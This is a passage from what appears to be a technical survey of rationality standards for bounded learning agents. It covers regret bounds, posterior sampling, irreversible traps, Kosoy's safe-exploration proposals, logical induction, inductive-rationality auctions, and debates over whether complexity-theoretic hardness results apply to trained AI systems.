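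Russell and Subramanian prove that learning can find a nearly optimal program for devices like the mail sorter. If each learned procedure is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of a procedure's quality is within $\varepsilon_q$ of the truth, the resulting program is within $\varepsilon+2\varepsilon_q$ of the best. With both errors at 0.01, the loss is at most 0.03 per letter. The theorem assumes that a learning algorithm can find such procedures, that the letters in training resemble those in use, and that how the machine handles one letter does not affect later ones. Because of this last assumption, the theorem does not cover environments with traps.

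Trained agents may perform worse after deployment. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measure how much value an agent loses by not taking the best action at each step. They divide the difference between the loss in training and the loss in deployment into one part from changes in the environment and one from imperfect generalisation. In their experiments on two small simulated tasks, changes in the environment made the agents less rational, and training on varied environments helped. Their theorem bounds only the difference between the two losses, which is zero for an agent that performs equally badly in training and deployment. A small difference therefore does not show that training has found a good program.

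However long the search, evolution or training can at most find the best program that the machine can run. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's result on unlimited preparation suggests that for some POMDPs no practical program is optimal. Finding the best program that fits the machine is NP-complete for policies with a fixed number of memory states, so no fast training method can do it for every environment unless P = NP.

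## The view that guarantees on learning are the standard

The program that does best on average across a range of environments may still do badly in the one it faces. Learning theorists usually require instead that, whichever environment on a list is the true one, the agent eventually does about as well as an agent that knew it from the start. Simple algorithms can meet this standard without planning over beliefs if the environments contain no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can't recover from. If there are traps, the standard is sometimes impossible to meet and sometimes dangerous to aim for.

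### How to state the guarantee

Bayesian regret is the expected regret from the lever table, written for any prior:

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi)=\sum_i b(i)\,\big[V_i^*-V_i^{\pi}\big]$$

Here $V_i^*$ is the most that any policy can earn under hypothesis $i$, and $V_i^\pi$ is what policy $\pi$ earns under it. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns total regret into average regret per step, and a prior is learnable if the agent can bring this average to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. On a finite list of hypotheses, this happens only if the per-step regret under every hypothesis also goes to zero. Low Bayesian regret therefore guarantees low regret in the true environment, provided the list contains it.

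Asymptotic optimality depends only on the reward an agent can still earn. The gap after a history $h_t$ is $V^*(h_t)-V^\pi(h_t)$, the best achievable future value minus the policy's own. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time does. An agent that pulls the worse of two arms on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better arm on all other days, meets the weak condition on this problem but not the strong one, because its mistakes become ever rarer but never stop.

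One can also bound the number of steps on which the gap exceeds some $\varepsilon$. Kolter and Ng's bound has this form, with the Bayes-optimal value as the benchmark.

These definitions treat traps differently. If the new lever is bad and the agent pulls it on the first day, its regret is 10, which is everything it could have earned. A bound on poor steps counts this as a single poor step, and asymptotic optimality ignores it.

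### How posterior sampling works

The idea of posterior sampling dates from 1933, and many papers call it Thompson sampling. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a regret bound for an agent that acts in episodes of $\tau$ steps, with a reset to a starting state before each:

1. Draw one MDP from the current beliefs.
2. Find the best policy for that MDP, as if it were certainly the true one.
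3. Follow this policy until the episode ends.
4. Update the beliefs on everything that happened, and start again.

In each episode, the agent solves one ordinary MDP, which is fast, and does not plan over future beliefs. It explores because its beliefs are spread out. If a policy has a 10 per cent chance of being the best, the agent uses it with 10 per cent probability. Osband and colleagues point out that the method is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of Bayes-optimal behaviour.

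The proof uses the fact that, given the history so far, the true MDP and the drawn MDP have the same probability distribution. The best achievable value in the true MDP therefore equals, on average, the value of the agent's policy in the drawn MDP. This means that expected regret equals the expected difference between the reward the drawn MDP predicts for the policy and the reward the agent receives. That difference can be positive on average only if the drawn MDP is wrong about states and actions that the agent goes on to try, and trying them provides the data that corrects the error.

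With $S$ states, $A$ actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and $T$ steps in all, expected regret is at most of the order of

$$\tau S\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)}$$

for any prior over such MDPs. Four times as much experience roughly halves the bound on average regret per step.

The resets matter because a machine that breaks in one episode works again in the next. According to *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016), earlier guarantees for agents that never reset assumed there is a state that the process keeps returning to under any policy. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) assumes instead that the environment has a finite diameter $D$, the expected time to travel between the two states hardest to connect. Its regret bound grows in proportion to $D\sqrt T$. A trap makes the diameter infinite, and the paper notes that a finite diameter is understood to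 be necessary for any algorithm to have an interesting bound. Even a repairable mistake weakens the guarantee if the repair is slow. If a broken machine took 1,000 days to mend, $D$ would be about 1,000, which would raise the regret bound for the whole environment.

### A fresh draw each day at the lever machine

Suppose that a bad new lever pays nothing but does no damage. An agent that draws a hypothesis each morning tries the new lever on the first day it draws "good", which takes two days on average. If the lever is good, the agent loses 1 for each day it waited, or 1 in expectation. If the lever is bad, the agent loses 1 on the day it tries the lever. Expected total regret is at most 1 however patient the agent is, so average regret per day goes to zero.

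In the original example, a bad lever destroys the machine. Inspecting isn't optimal under either hypothesis, so the agent never inspects. Half the time it draws "good" and pulls the new lever, which is worth 10 on average. Otherwise it pulls the safe lever, learns nothing, and faces the same situation tomorrow. Its value therefore satisfies

$$V=\tfrac12\cdot10+\tfrac12\,(1+0.9V)$$

which gives $V=10$, against 13.5 for inspecting first. Drawing less often doesn't help, because the agent only switches between two policies that are each worth 10. If the lever is bad, the chance that the machine survives ten days is 1 in 1,024.

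More patience makes no difference either. The table gives average regret per day:

| Discount factor | Inspect first | Posterior sampling | Best policy if inspection is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.0015 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The prior is learnable when inspection is available, but posterior sampling fails to learn it. If inspection is removed, no policy does better than 0.5, so the prior is not learnable.

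### Agents that try everything

Asymptotic optimality is a risky requirement, even though it doesn't count past damage against an agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment ends up, with probability 1, either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that the true environment never offers close to the maximum reward forever, which they call the "No Heaven" assumption.

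Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out some plan exactly 50 times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. Some computable environment behaves just like the true one until the plan's 51st execution, then gives maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never triggers the maximum reward. This contradicts its asymptotic optimality, so it must keep repeating every computable plan for as long as the opportunity recurs. If some plan has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent and keeps falling with further attempts. The agent can avoid this only if the opportunity disappears, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally could destroy itself.

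They prove a slightly weaker version for weak asymptotic optimality, which concerns opportunities that recur with some positive frequency. The theorems cover posterior sampling, BayesExp and Inq. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, a bounded-horizon agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Cohen or a co-author wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly. The child never tested this, but was bothered that the question would stay open.

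The argument needs an agent that treats every computable environment as possible. An agent that considers fewer environments may be able to rule out a heaven that takes 51 attempts to reach. A Bayes-optimal agent can consider them all and still stop exploring, as Cohen and colleagues show with an example. One action always pays 1/2. The other pays 0 until some unknown day and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the day never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action on the first day is worth 0.59 a day on average, which is more than the safe 0.5. If the agent tries it on day 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the day never comes has risen to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries it again. It may miss a reward of 1 a day that begins on day 101, so it isn't asymptotically optimal, but its choice seems reasonable.

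### Leaving exploration to someone else

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by deferring to a mentor, who chooses the action. It defers more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. The proof assumes that Mentee's prior includes the mentor's actual policy, and the safety of its exploration depends entirely on the mentor. Mentee is also an ideal agent, since it plans with a prior over all computable environments whenever it isn't deferring.

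Vanessa Kosoy earlier proved a related result for MDPs with finitely many visible states. If the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action, an agent can keep its total regret finite by taking only actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends such guarantees to infinitely many states. The agent's average regret and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero, even though mistakes can be permanent. The theorem requires that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones.

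Without a mentor, the agent needs some other safe option. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies an agent that can act or do nothing. Any algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret, because there is no limit to how bad one action can be. If every situation is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can bring average regret to zero. A cautious algorithm can do so when situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but its regret bound grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation.

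### Regret or Bayes-optimality

Kosoy, who leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, has built a research programme on learning guarantees. Its regret standard lets the discount factor approach 1 and counts every loss from the first day, so an agent that breaks the lever machine fails. The standard avoids the danger that Cohen and colleagues describe, but no agent can meet it in every computable environment. Kosoy's example is a panel with two buttons. One leads to heaven and the other to hell, nothing indicates which is which, and anyone who hasn't pressed a button within a minute goes to hell. No policy does well in both worlds, so a learnable list of environments must leave out at least one of them.

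Jessica Taylor, who has also worked on AI alignment, argued in an exchange with Kosoy that a theory should include both. Taylor preferred to give up on regret guarantees and maximise expected utility under a well-chosen prior. People handle threats such as nuclear war by thinking rather than by trial and error. An agent that used posterior sampling and gave a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be beneficial would have a 5 per cent chance of starting one in every learning period.

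Kosoy's main objection was that Bayes-optimality guarantees success only on average over imagined worlds, whereas intelligent agents succeed in the actual one. Kosoy gave the example of an agent that never lifts its left arm because it thinks doing so might send it to hell, and called this "Bayesian paranoia". Taylor replied that agents can succeed in the actual world without a guarantee, because evolution selected the priors that worked from among many.

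Kosoy also doubted that fast algorithms could approach Bayes-optimality in general, though there was no proof at the time. The NP-hardness result for priors with traps supports this doubt. The result counts against Taylor's proposal as a method but not as a standard, because expected utility can still rank policies when regret cannot vanish.

Regret also depends on how one divides up uncertainty. In the lever machine without inspection, we can replace the two hypotheses with a single one in which the machine tosses a fair coin at the start to decide whether the new lever is good. An agent that knows this hypothesis is true still doesn't know how the coin fell, so the best it can do is 10. The regret of always pulling the safe lever drops from 5 to 0, although the agent faces the same gamble.

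### Kosoy's breakdown of the problem

Traps create two problems in Kosoy's programme. Planning becomes intractable, and guarantees that hold in every environment become impossible. For the second problem, Kosoy's remedy depends on what the guarantee was for:

- **A certificate of safety.** A subjective regret bound can replace it. Such a bound limits the expected loss as calculated from a set of beliefs, not the loss in each possible environment.
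- **An explanation of success in the real world.** Here the agent starts from a safe baseline policy. People get theirs from what others have taught them. An AI system could get one by imitating people, or by choosing at random among the better actions that a person might take.
- **A measure of how fast an agent learns.** One can redescribe the prior, as in the coin example, so that regret counts only what the agent is able to learn. Kosoy expects that many suitable redescriptions usually exist but has not proved it.

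For the first problem, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's overview of the programme from 2023, proposes to look for approximation algorithms. One possible score for a policy $\pi$ is the share it achieves of the possible improvement over a baseline $\pi_0$:

$$\frac{V^{\pi}-V^{\pi_0}}{V^{*}-V^{\pi_0}}$$

where $V^*$ is the Bayes-optimal value. With the safe lever as the baseline, an agent that inspects on the second day gets 3.15/3.5, or 90 per cent, and posterior sampling gets nothing.

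The switch problem limits the guarantees possible under such a score. When each clause has three variables, a baseline can easily satisfy 7/8 of the clauses. Håstad's theorem implies that no fast algorithm can then guarantee any fixed share of the remaining improvement unless P = NP. A useful guarantee would have to restrict the prior or the baseline, or weaken as the number of hypotheses grows.

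### Expanding the set of safe actions

Kosoy's most concrete proposal for traps is the expanding safety envelope. Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe in each state if that hypothesis is true. A safe action loses no long-term value for a very patient agent, and every state must have at least one safe action that is also optimal. The agent then proceeds in rounds:

1. It chooses at random among the actions that are safe under every remaining hypothesis. If there are none, the procedure fails.
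2. It continues until it has learned how these actions work in the states it keeps visiting.
3. It drops the hypotheses that this evidence rules out. More actions may now be safe under all that remain, and the next round includes them.

On the lever machine, the safe lever and inspection are safe under both hypotheses, while the new lever is safe only if it is good. The agent alternates at random between the first two until it observes the light, then pulls the better lever. This policy is worth 13.18, compared with 13.5 for inspecting at once. Its total regret stays below 2 however patient the agent is, so its average regret approaches zero as patience grows. If inspection is impossible, the agent pulls the safe lever forever. This is the best policy that uses only actions the agent can discover to be safe, and Kosoy suggests using such a policy as the benchmark for performance.

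Deciding whether a prior is learnable is NP-hard in general, but Kosoy claims that one can decide in polynomial time whether this particular procedure will find enough safe actions to act optimally. The argument, which is only a sketch, is that under each hypothesis random exploration settles into one of several non-overlapping sets of states, so a computer never has to track more sets than there are states. The prediction is faster because the procedure does not try to solve hard cases. In the switch problem, it can set the early switches so that the remaining hypotheses conflict over a later switch, even if another combination would have worked under all of them.

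This caution can sacrifice a lot of reward. If inspection is impossible and the new lever is good with a probability of 99.9 per cent, the procedure still gets 10, while pulling the new lever would get 19.98 on average. A prior over very many environments makes this worse, because almost any action is a trap under some hypothesis with a tiny probability. Kosoy acknowledges that with a rich prior an agent can discover safe actions only approximately. The proposed remedy is a guarantee that starts whenever the agent's beliefs come close to a simpler prior on which the procedure works. It is not known whether a fast algorithm can provide such a guarantee, and regret bounds for the procedure itself are also an open problem.

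### Learning about computations

A metacognitive agent, in Kosoy's sense, can act in the world and can also run programs and observe their output. It has beliefs about what programs will output, including programs that calculate the predictions of its own prior. Running a program rarely does permanent harm, so the agent can learn about computations by trial and error even when it can't safely learn about the world that way. It then plans using what it has learned.

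An agent with twenty new levers might, for example, simulate the machine and find that inspecting never breaks anything. It could then plan with this simple rule instead of the full prior. Kosoy hopes for an "opportunistic" guarantee, under which the agent benefits whenever its current beliefs allow a simplification that it can learn and use. No published theorem establishes this for environments with traps. Such a guarantee would be consistent with the hardness results because it would be weak when no useful simplification exists.

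### Results from 2025 and 2026

The recent theorems from Kosoy's programme mostly address a different difficulty, that the true environment may not be on the agent's list. This is hard to avoid when two learners face each other, because a strategy that does well against every strategy on some list may not itself be on that list. At least one learner may therefore meet an opponent it had not considered. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) addresses this by studying hypotheses that only partly describe the environment. In one class of MDPs it covers, a hypothesis makes a prediction about a single recommended action in each state and leaves the results of all other actions open.

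Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, ask when an agent can learn from such hypotheses quickly. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible outcome distributions for each arm, and an adversary picks one from the set in every round. The problem has no states, so there are no traps. If the true hypothesis only limits an arm's average payoff to between 0.8 and 1.2, the arm's guaranteed value is 0.8. The agent has to do nearly as well as the arm with the highest guaranteed value. They prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can do this with total regret of about $\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds, if the constraints on average outcomes are linear and the sets of arms and outcomes are balls. No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt T$ by more than logarithmic factors, and several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard.

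Kosoy and Pathak's definition of an efficient learner requires total regret over $T$ rounds to stay below a polynomial in the problem's size times $T^{1-\alpha}$, for some fixed $\alpha>0$. If average regret only had to vanish eventually, a slow algorithm could postpone its long calculations until so many rounds had passed that its running time counted as polynomial in $T$.

Researchers have begun to test worst-case planning on problems with traps. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a two-armed bandit in which the arm with the higher reward may be a trap. Bayesian agents with the wrong prior, that the world was mostly safe, kept pulling the trapped arm and often suffered a catastrophe. Posterior sampling reduced the regret slightly but did not prevent this failure. An infra-Bayesian agent, which plans for the worst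 case among a set of probability distributions, was safer under the wrong prior, but in a relatively safe world its regret was much higher than the other agents'.

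## The view that resisting exploitation by efficient strategies is the standard

Classical coherence requires that no set of bets guarantee the agent a loss. An agent that is unsure about a complicated formula can fail this requirement even when nobody could work out in time which bets are safe. A weaker requirement is that no efficiently computable betting strategy should win unlimited amounts from the agent while risking only a limited amount.

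### A market in mathematical statements

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) apply this requirement to beliefs about mathematics by treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 0.7 means anyone can buy or sell the share for 70 cents. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and traders place orders that may depend on all prices so far. A trader is a program that must produce its order for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$.

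On each day, some ways of labelling statements true or false are still consistent, by simple logic, with the prover's list. Each such labelling $W$ puts a value on what a trader holds. If $T_i$ is the trader's order on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives, the trader exploits the market when the numbers

$$W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)$$

have a lower limit but no upper limit, taken over all days $n$ and all labellings still possible on day $n$. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

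Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and its profit then grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. If two statements cost 20 and 30 cents and the prover has shown that at least one is true, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

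Traders' orders must change continuously with prices. Otherwise, no price would work for the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today". Traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents, because it would then be true, and sell it at 50 cents or more. If their orders are continuous, at some price in between they neither buy nor sell.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can generate such prices. Each day, their algorithm includes more traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders. It limits each trader's losses to a fixed budget and combines their orders, with less weight on traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true.

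The criterion implies that every price converges and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. Prices also become accurate before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes so long on input $n$ that nobody can run it by day $n$. The statements "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" are easy to write down, so the price of the statement for input $n$ on day $n$ approaches $1. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is 7" on day $n$ approaches 10 cents. A logical inductor can thus represent uncertainty about a calculation it has not finished, which a Bayes-adaptive model cannot.

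The algorithm is far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal", and they prove that no program can calculate how long a logical inductor takes to recognise provable statements. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether any statement is provable by checking whether its price had risen by the calculated time, but provability is undecidable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper bound on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task needs.

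### Programs that bid for decisions

A logical inductor has beliefs but does not make decisions. Choosing the action with the highest expected reward under its prices does not work, because the prices may be unreasonable for actions the agent never takes. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) therefore judge choices directly in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. In each round, the agent picks one option from a finite set, states an estimate $e_t$ of its reward, and then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1.

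The agent considers a list of programs, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward $h_t$ in every round. (Oesterheld and colleagues call these programs hypotheses, but they are not candidate environments.) The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** The average of $e_t-r_t$ does not stay above zero in the long run.
- **Coverage.** If a program promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent has to follow the program's recommendation in some set of test rounds $M$, and the total of $r_t-h_t$ over those tests must fall without limit.

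Suppose in round $t$ the agent chooses between a sure 0.6 and a ticket that pays the binary digit of π at position $2^t$. An ideal Bayesian would know every digit. By round 100, a real agent using known methods would need about $10^{30}$ steps to compute the digit, so the sensible choice is 0.6.

This choice follows from the two conditions. If a program recommends the sure option and promises 0.6, the option always pays that amount, so tests never produce evidence against the program. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.6 in all but finitely many rounds. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.6 on average. If it cannot predict the digits better than chance, tickets pay only 0.5 on average, so it has to take the sure option in nearly every round.

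Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction:

1. Each program bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every program gets a small allowance. Allowances shrink over time, but each program's total grows without limit.

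One allowance they suggest is $1/(ni^2)$ for program $i$ in round $n$. In the π example, let program 1 recommend the sure 0.6 and let program 2 always promise 1 for the ticket. Program 2 receives about 3.6 in total over the first million rounds. It must bid at least 0.6 to win and gets back only 0.5 on average, so it loses at least 0.1 per win on average and can win at most about 36 times on average. It never disappears, so the agent can still notice if the tickets start to pay more.

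The agent needs promises because its tests of programs can be biased. Suppose the agent followed whichever program had earned more in the past. One program always takes the largest number on offer, and another takes the smallest number above one half. If the agent tries the better program only when all the numbers are small, the worse one will look better. Promises adjust for this because the agent compares each reward with the amount promised for that round.

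The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the programs it considers. If it had only the same amount, one of the programs could predict the agent's choice and recommend a different option, with an estimated reward of 1 that the agent would never test.

Oesterheld and colleagues reject vanishing regret as a general standard because the environment may respond to what the agent is likely to do. Suppose option A gives a reward of $1/4+p/2$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent picks A, and option B always gives $p/4$ more than A. An agent that always picks A receives 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because B would have given 1. An agent that always picks B has no regret but receives 0.25, the lowest expected reward possible here.

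Unlike bounded optimality, their theory also doesn't require the designer to find the best program for a machine, which is usually intractable. The auction works for any list of programs that a computer can generate, but the theory requires the agent to behave sensibly only in the long run.

### Coherent choices that a computer can make in time

Another approach is to keep the classical definition of rational choice and determine which agents could satisfy it. Camara (2022), in *Complexity in Economic Theory*, adds to expected-utility theory the axiom that some algorithm must produce the agent's choices in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description. Camara applies this axiom to decisions with many parts, such as an investor's choices about many assets, where the agent may freely combine the options for each part.

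If P ≠ NP and the parts are interchangeable, the only utility functions that survive have the form

$$u(x)=f(x_1)+f(x_2)+\dots+f(x_n)$$

An agent with such a utility function can decide each part without looking at the others, which economists call narrow bracketing. For an investor who cares only about total income, the theorem allows only risk neutrality. A risk-averse investor would have to consider how the assets move together, and choosing optimally from every menu would then be intractable.

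Camara illustrates the difficulty with fruit that spoils. The agent can eat only one piece. A coin is flipped once, and for each of two fruits the agent chooses in advance whether to receive it on heads or on tails. Choosing heads for one fruit and tails for the other guarantees a piece to eat, which is worth 1. A narrow bracketer considers each fruit separately, so heads and tails look equally good, and it may choose heads for both and get 0.5 on average.

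With many fruits and many possible chance events, this becomes the switch problem. Each clause of a formula is an equally likely event, and each fruit stands for a variable that the agent sets to true or false. The agent receives a fruit if its setting satisfies the clause that occurs. The best plan satisfies as many clauses as possible, and finding it is NP-hard even with two variables per clause.

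When the parts are not interchangeable, some less narrow rules are also tractable. Someone deciding where to live can work out for each city how much petrol and how many snow boots to buy, treating each product separately, and then compare the cities. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing and shows that it is tractable when few enough parts of the decision interact. The proof that only such rules are tractable needs an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, a strengthened Exponential Time Hypothesis that also covers algorithms given a short hint for each input length. The theorem for interchangeable parts does not need this assumption.

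Camara's result shows that narrow bracketing, which psychologists usually treat as a mistake, can be rational for an agent with limited time. "Rational" here means only that the choices maximise *some* utility function, which need not represent what the agent wants. Assuming slightly more than P ≠ NP, Camara proves that for many objectives, no tractable agent can both maximise some expected utility and guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result by its own objective. Tractable algorithms that are not exactly coherent can guarantee at least half of the best result.

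This is evidence against exact coherence as a standard for bounded agents, because they can do far better by making choices that no utility function explains. The theorem does not show whether an efficient strategy could exploit agents that choose this way, so it is not evidence against the weaker requirement that agents resist exploitation by efficient strategies.

One objection is that these results rest on worst cases. Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, considers an algorithm that takes a minute on 99 per cent of menus and a year on the rest. An agent could stop the algorithm after a minute and, if it hasn't produced an answer, settle for a worse option. Camara agrees that this may be reasonable, but points out that the standard definition of rationality requires the best choice every time. On this view, anyone who dislikes worst-case analysis should relax the definition of rationality.

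### One irreversible choice

None of these standards constrains a single decision much. Camara's axiom allows an agent to make any choice from one fixed menu, since an algorithm can store the answer. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor after changes to its prices on any finite number of days. The conditions of Oesterheld and colleagues allow any behaviour in the first million rounds.

In the auction, with an allowance of $1/(ni^2)$, the tenth program on the list needs more than $10^{25}$ rounds before it has enough to bid 0.6. Even if that program could predict the digits of π perfectly, the agent would not try it until then. An allowance of $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ cuts the wait to about a thousand rounds, but it permits more overestimation, and the thousandth program would still wait about 90 billion rounds. Bossaerts and colleagues similarly point out that classical coherence guarantees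 consistent choices but not fast learning. They argue that an organism whose survival depends on adapting quickly should put learning speed first.

For the lever machine, the conditions allow either choice on the first day, but they don't allow the agent to pull the safe lever forever. If the rewards are halved to fit between 0 and 1, the safe lever pays 0.5 and a good new lever pays 1. Suppose one program on the agent's list always recommends the new lever and promises 1. If the agent never pulls that lever, it has no evidence against the program, so the agent's estimate must be at least 1 in all but finitely many rounds. But it earns at most 0.5 a day, so it would be overestimating. To meet both conditions, it must eventually pull the new lever, even if it has inspected the machine and seen a red light. In the auction, if this program is second on the list and its only rival promises 0.5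 for the safe lever, it wins within the first week.

The danger resembles the one Cohen and colleagues found for asymptotically optimal agents. A designer could remove reckless programs from the list, but the agent's safety would then depend on the designer knowing which programs are reckless.

The conditions also give the agent no reason to inspect. The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues covers only the reward in the current round, and inspecting earns nothing on the day it is done. A program that recommends inspecting can therefore accurately promise only a reward of 0. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a different type of auction could take several decisions into account together, but they do not develop the idea.

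The theory does recommend inspecting if each round is a complete run on a new machine and the options are whole plans. The plan "inspect, then pull the better lever" earns 13.5 on average, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agent eventually earns at least as much on average as any such plan would. This requires an endless supply of machines, so that breaking one does not affect later rounds.

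Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their guarantees are long-run ones. They say that no theory could specify the best way to use a fixed amount of computing time, such as ten hours, on every problem. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that simplified versions will be more practical, for example a market for one limited subject with only very fast traders and approximate prices. They leave open whether such a market would learn logical patterns well.

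## Do worst-case results apply to trained AI systems?

The hardness theorems show that no fast algorithm plans well in every environment, without showing that any particular environment is difficult. How much they limit an AI system depends on the problems it is given and what it learned in training. Researchers disagree about how much we can infer about either from a general theorem.

### Contrived instances and real ones

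Hardness proofs use environments designed to encode a logical formula, such as the switch problem, where the right setting for one switch may depend on all the others. The machine with twenty levers needs only a one-line rule, because its levers do not interact. If real environments are more like the levers than the switches, the theorems matter little in practice. Training can also find the one-line rule without anyone describing the structure that makes it work, because training keeps whatever behavior earns reward in the sampled environments.

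*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) objects to a similar argument about people. Many cognitive scientists model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner and, when critics call the calculations intractable, answer that the mind approximates them. The paper's example is finding the most probable explanation, such as the combination of diseases that best accounts for a patient's symptoms. Finding the best combination is NP-hard. So are finding one whose probability is close to the highest and finding one whose probability is at least $q$, for any fixed $q$ between 0 and 1.

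Programmers may find this hard to believe, because their approximation algorithms are often fast and accurate. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that these algorithms do well only on some inputs, while the model is meant to cover all of them. To make the model tractable, researchers have to specify which inputs the mind deals with and prove that the calculation is easy for those inputs.

Suppose 100 yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each depends directly only on the one before. A computer can go along the chain and store, for each value of the current variable, the best combination of earlier values. This takes about 400 multiplications, although there are $2^{100}$ combinations. More generally, exact calculation is tractable when a network has bounded treewidth, which roughly means that it is close to a tree. Approximation is then unnecessary. Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized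 Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that researchers know less about which restrictions make approximation easy when exact calculation is still hard.

Both sides agree that structure makes problems easy, but they disagree about whether anyone has to identify it. A trained network can exploit structure that nobody has identified. But predicting that it will do well in a new environment requires a reason to think that the same structure exists there. An agent trained on machines with separate levers may learn to inspect them one at a time, and this habit could fail if the levers interact. Hard instances also occur in practice, since people design ciphers so that finding the key is as hard as possible.

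### Whether learning human behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, apply complexity theory to training itself. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw unlimited perfect examples of situations and human responses and may use any learning method. The task is to find a program of limited size whose responses are human-like slightly more often than chance. If people might respond in 5 out of 100 possible ways, for example, a random choice is human-like 5 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin that shrinks no faster than some power of the length of the situation's description.

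The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of random strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on new ones. A score above chance would show that the first case holds, so the method would solve an intractable problem.

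van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades can be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations. They also say that existing systems fail even the low standard in their theorem. That is hard to accept for at least one kind of behaviour, because language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies an error in the proof, which requires a learning method that works for every distribution a fast program can sample from, although Dr. Ingenia needs one that works only for human behaviour. The same proof would imply that no method can learn to tell bright images from dark ones, or to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, which neural networks learned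 to do in 2012. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular formula intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete. A fast algorithm can tell whether a formula is satisfiable if none of its clauses has more than two variables.

One could try to repair the argument by claiming that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so their behaviour includes functions that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy answers that it is far from obvious that people actually carry out arbitrary algorithms. Learning may become easier if the training data include the intermediate steps, and without those steps the task may become artificial, like predicting the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret random key.

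Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as an argument about human behaviour, but Guerzhoy does not show or claim that learning human behaviour is tractable. Similarly, applying worst-case hardness results for planning to a given AI system would require a separate argument that the system's environments include hard ones.

### Networks that learned Bayes-optimal play

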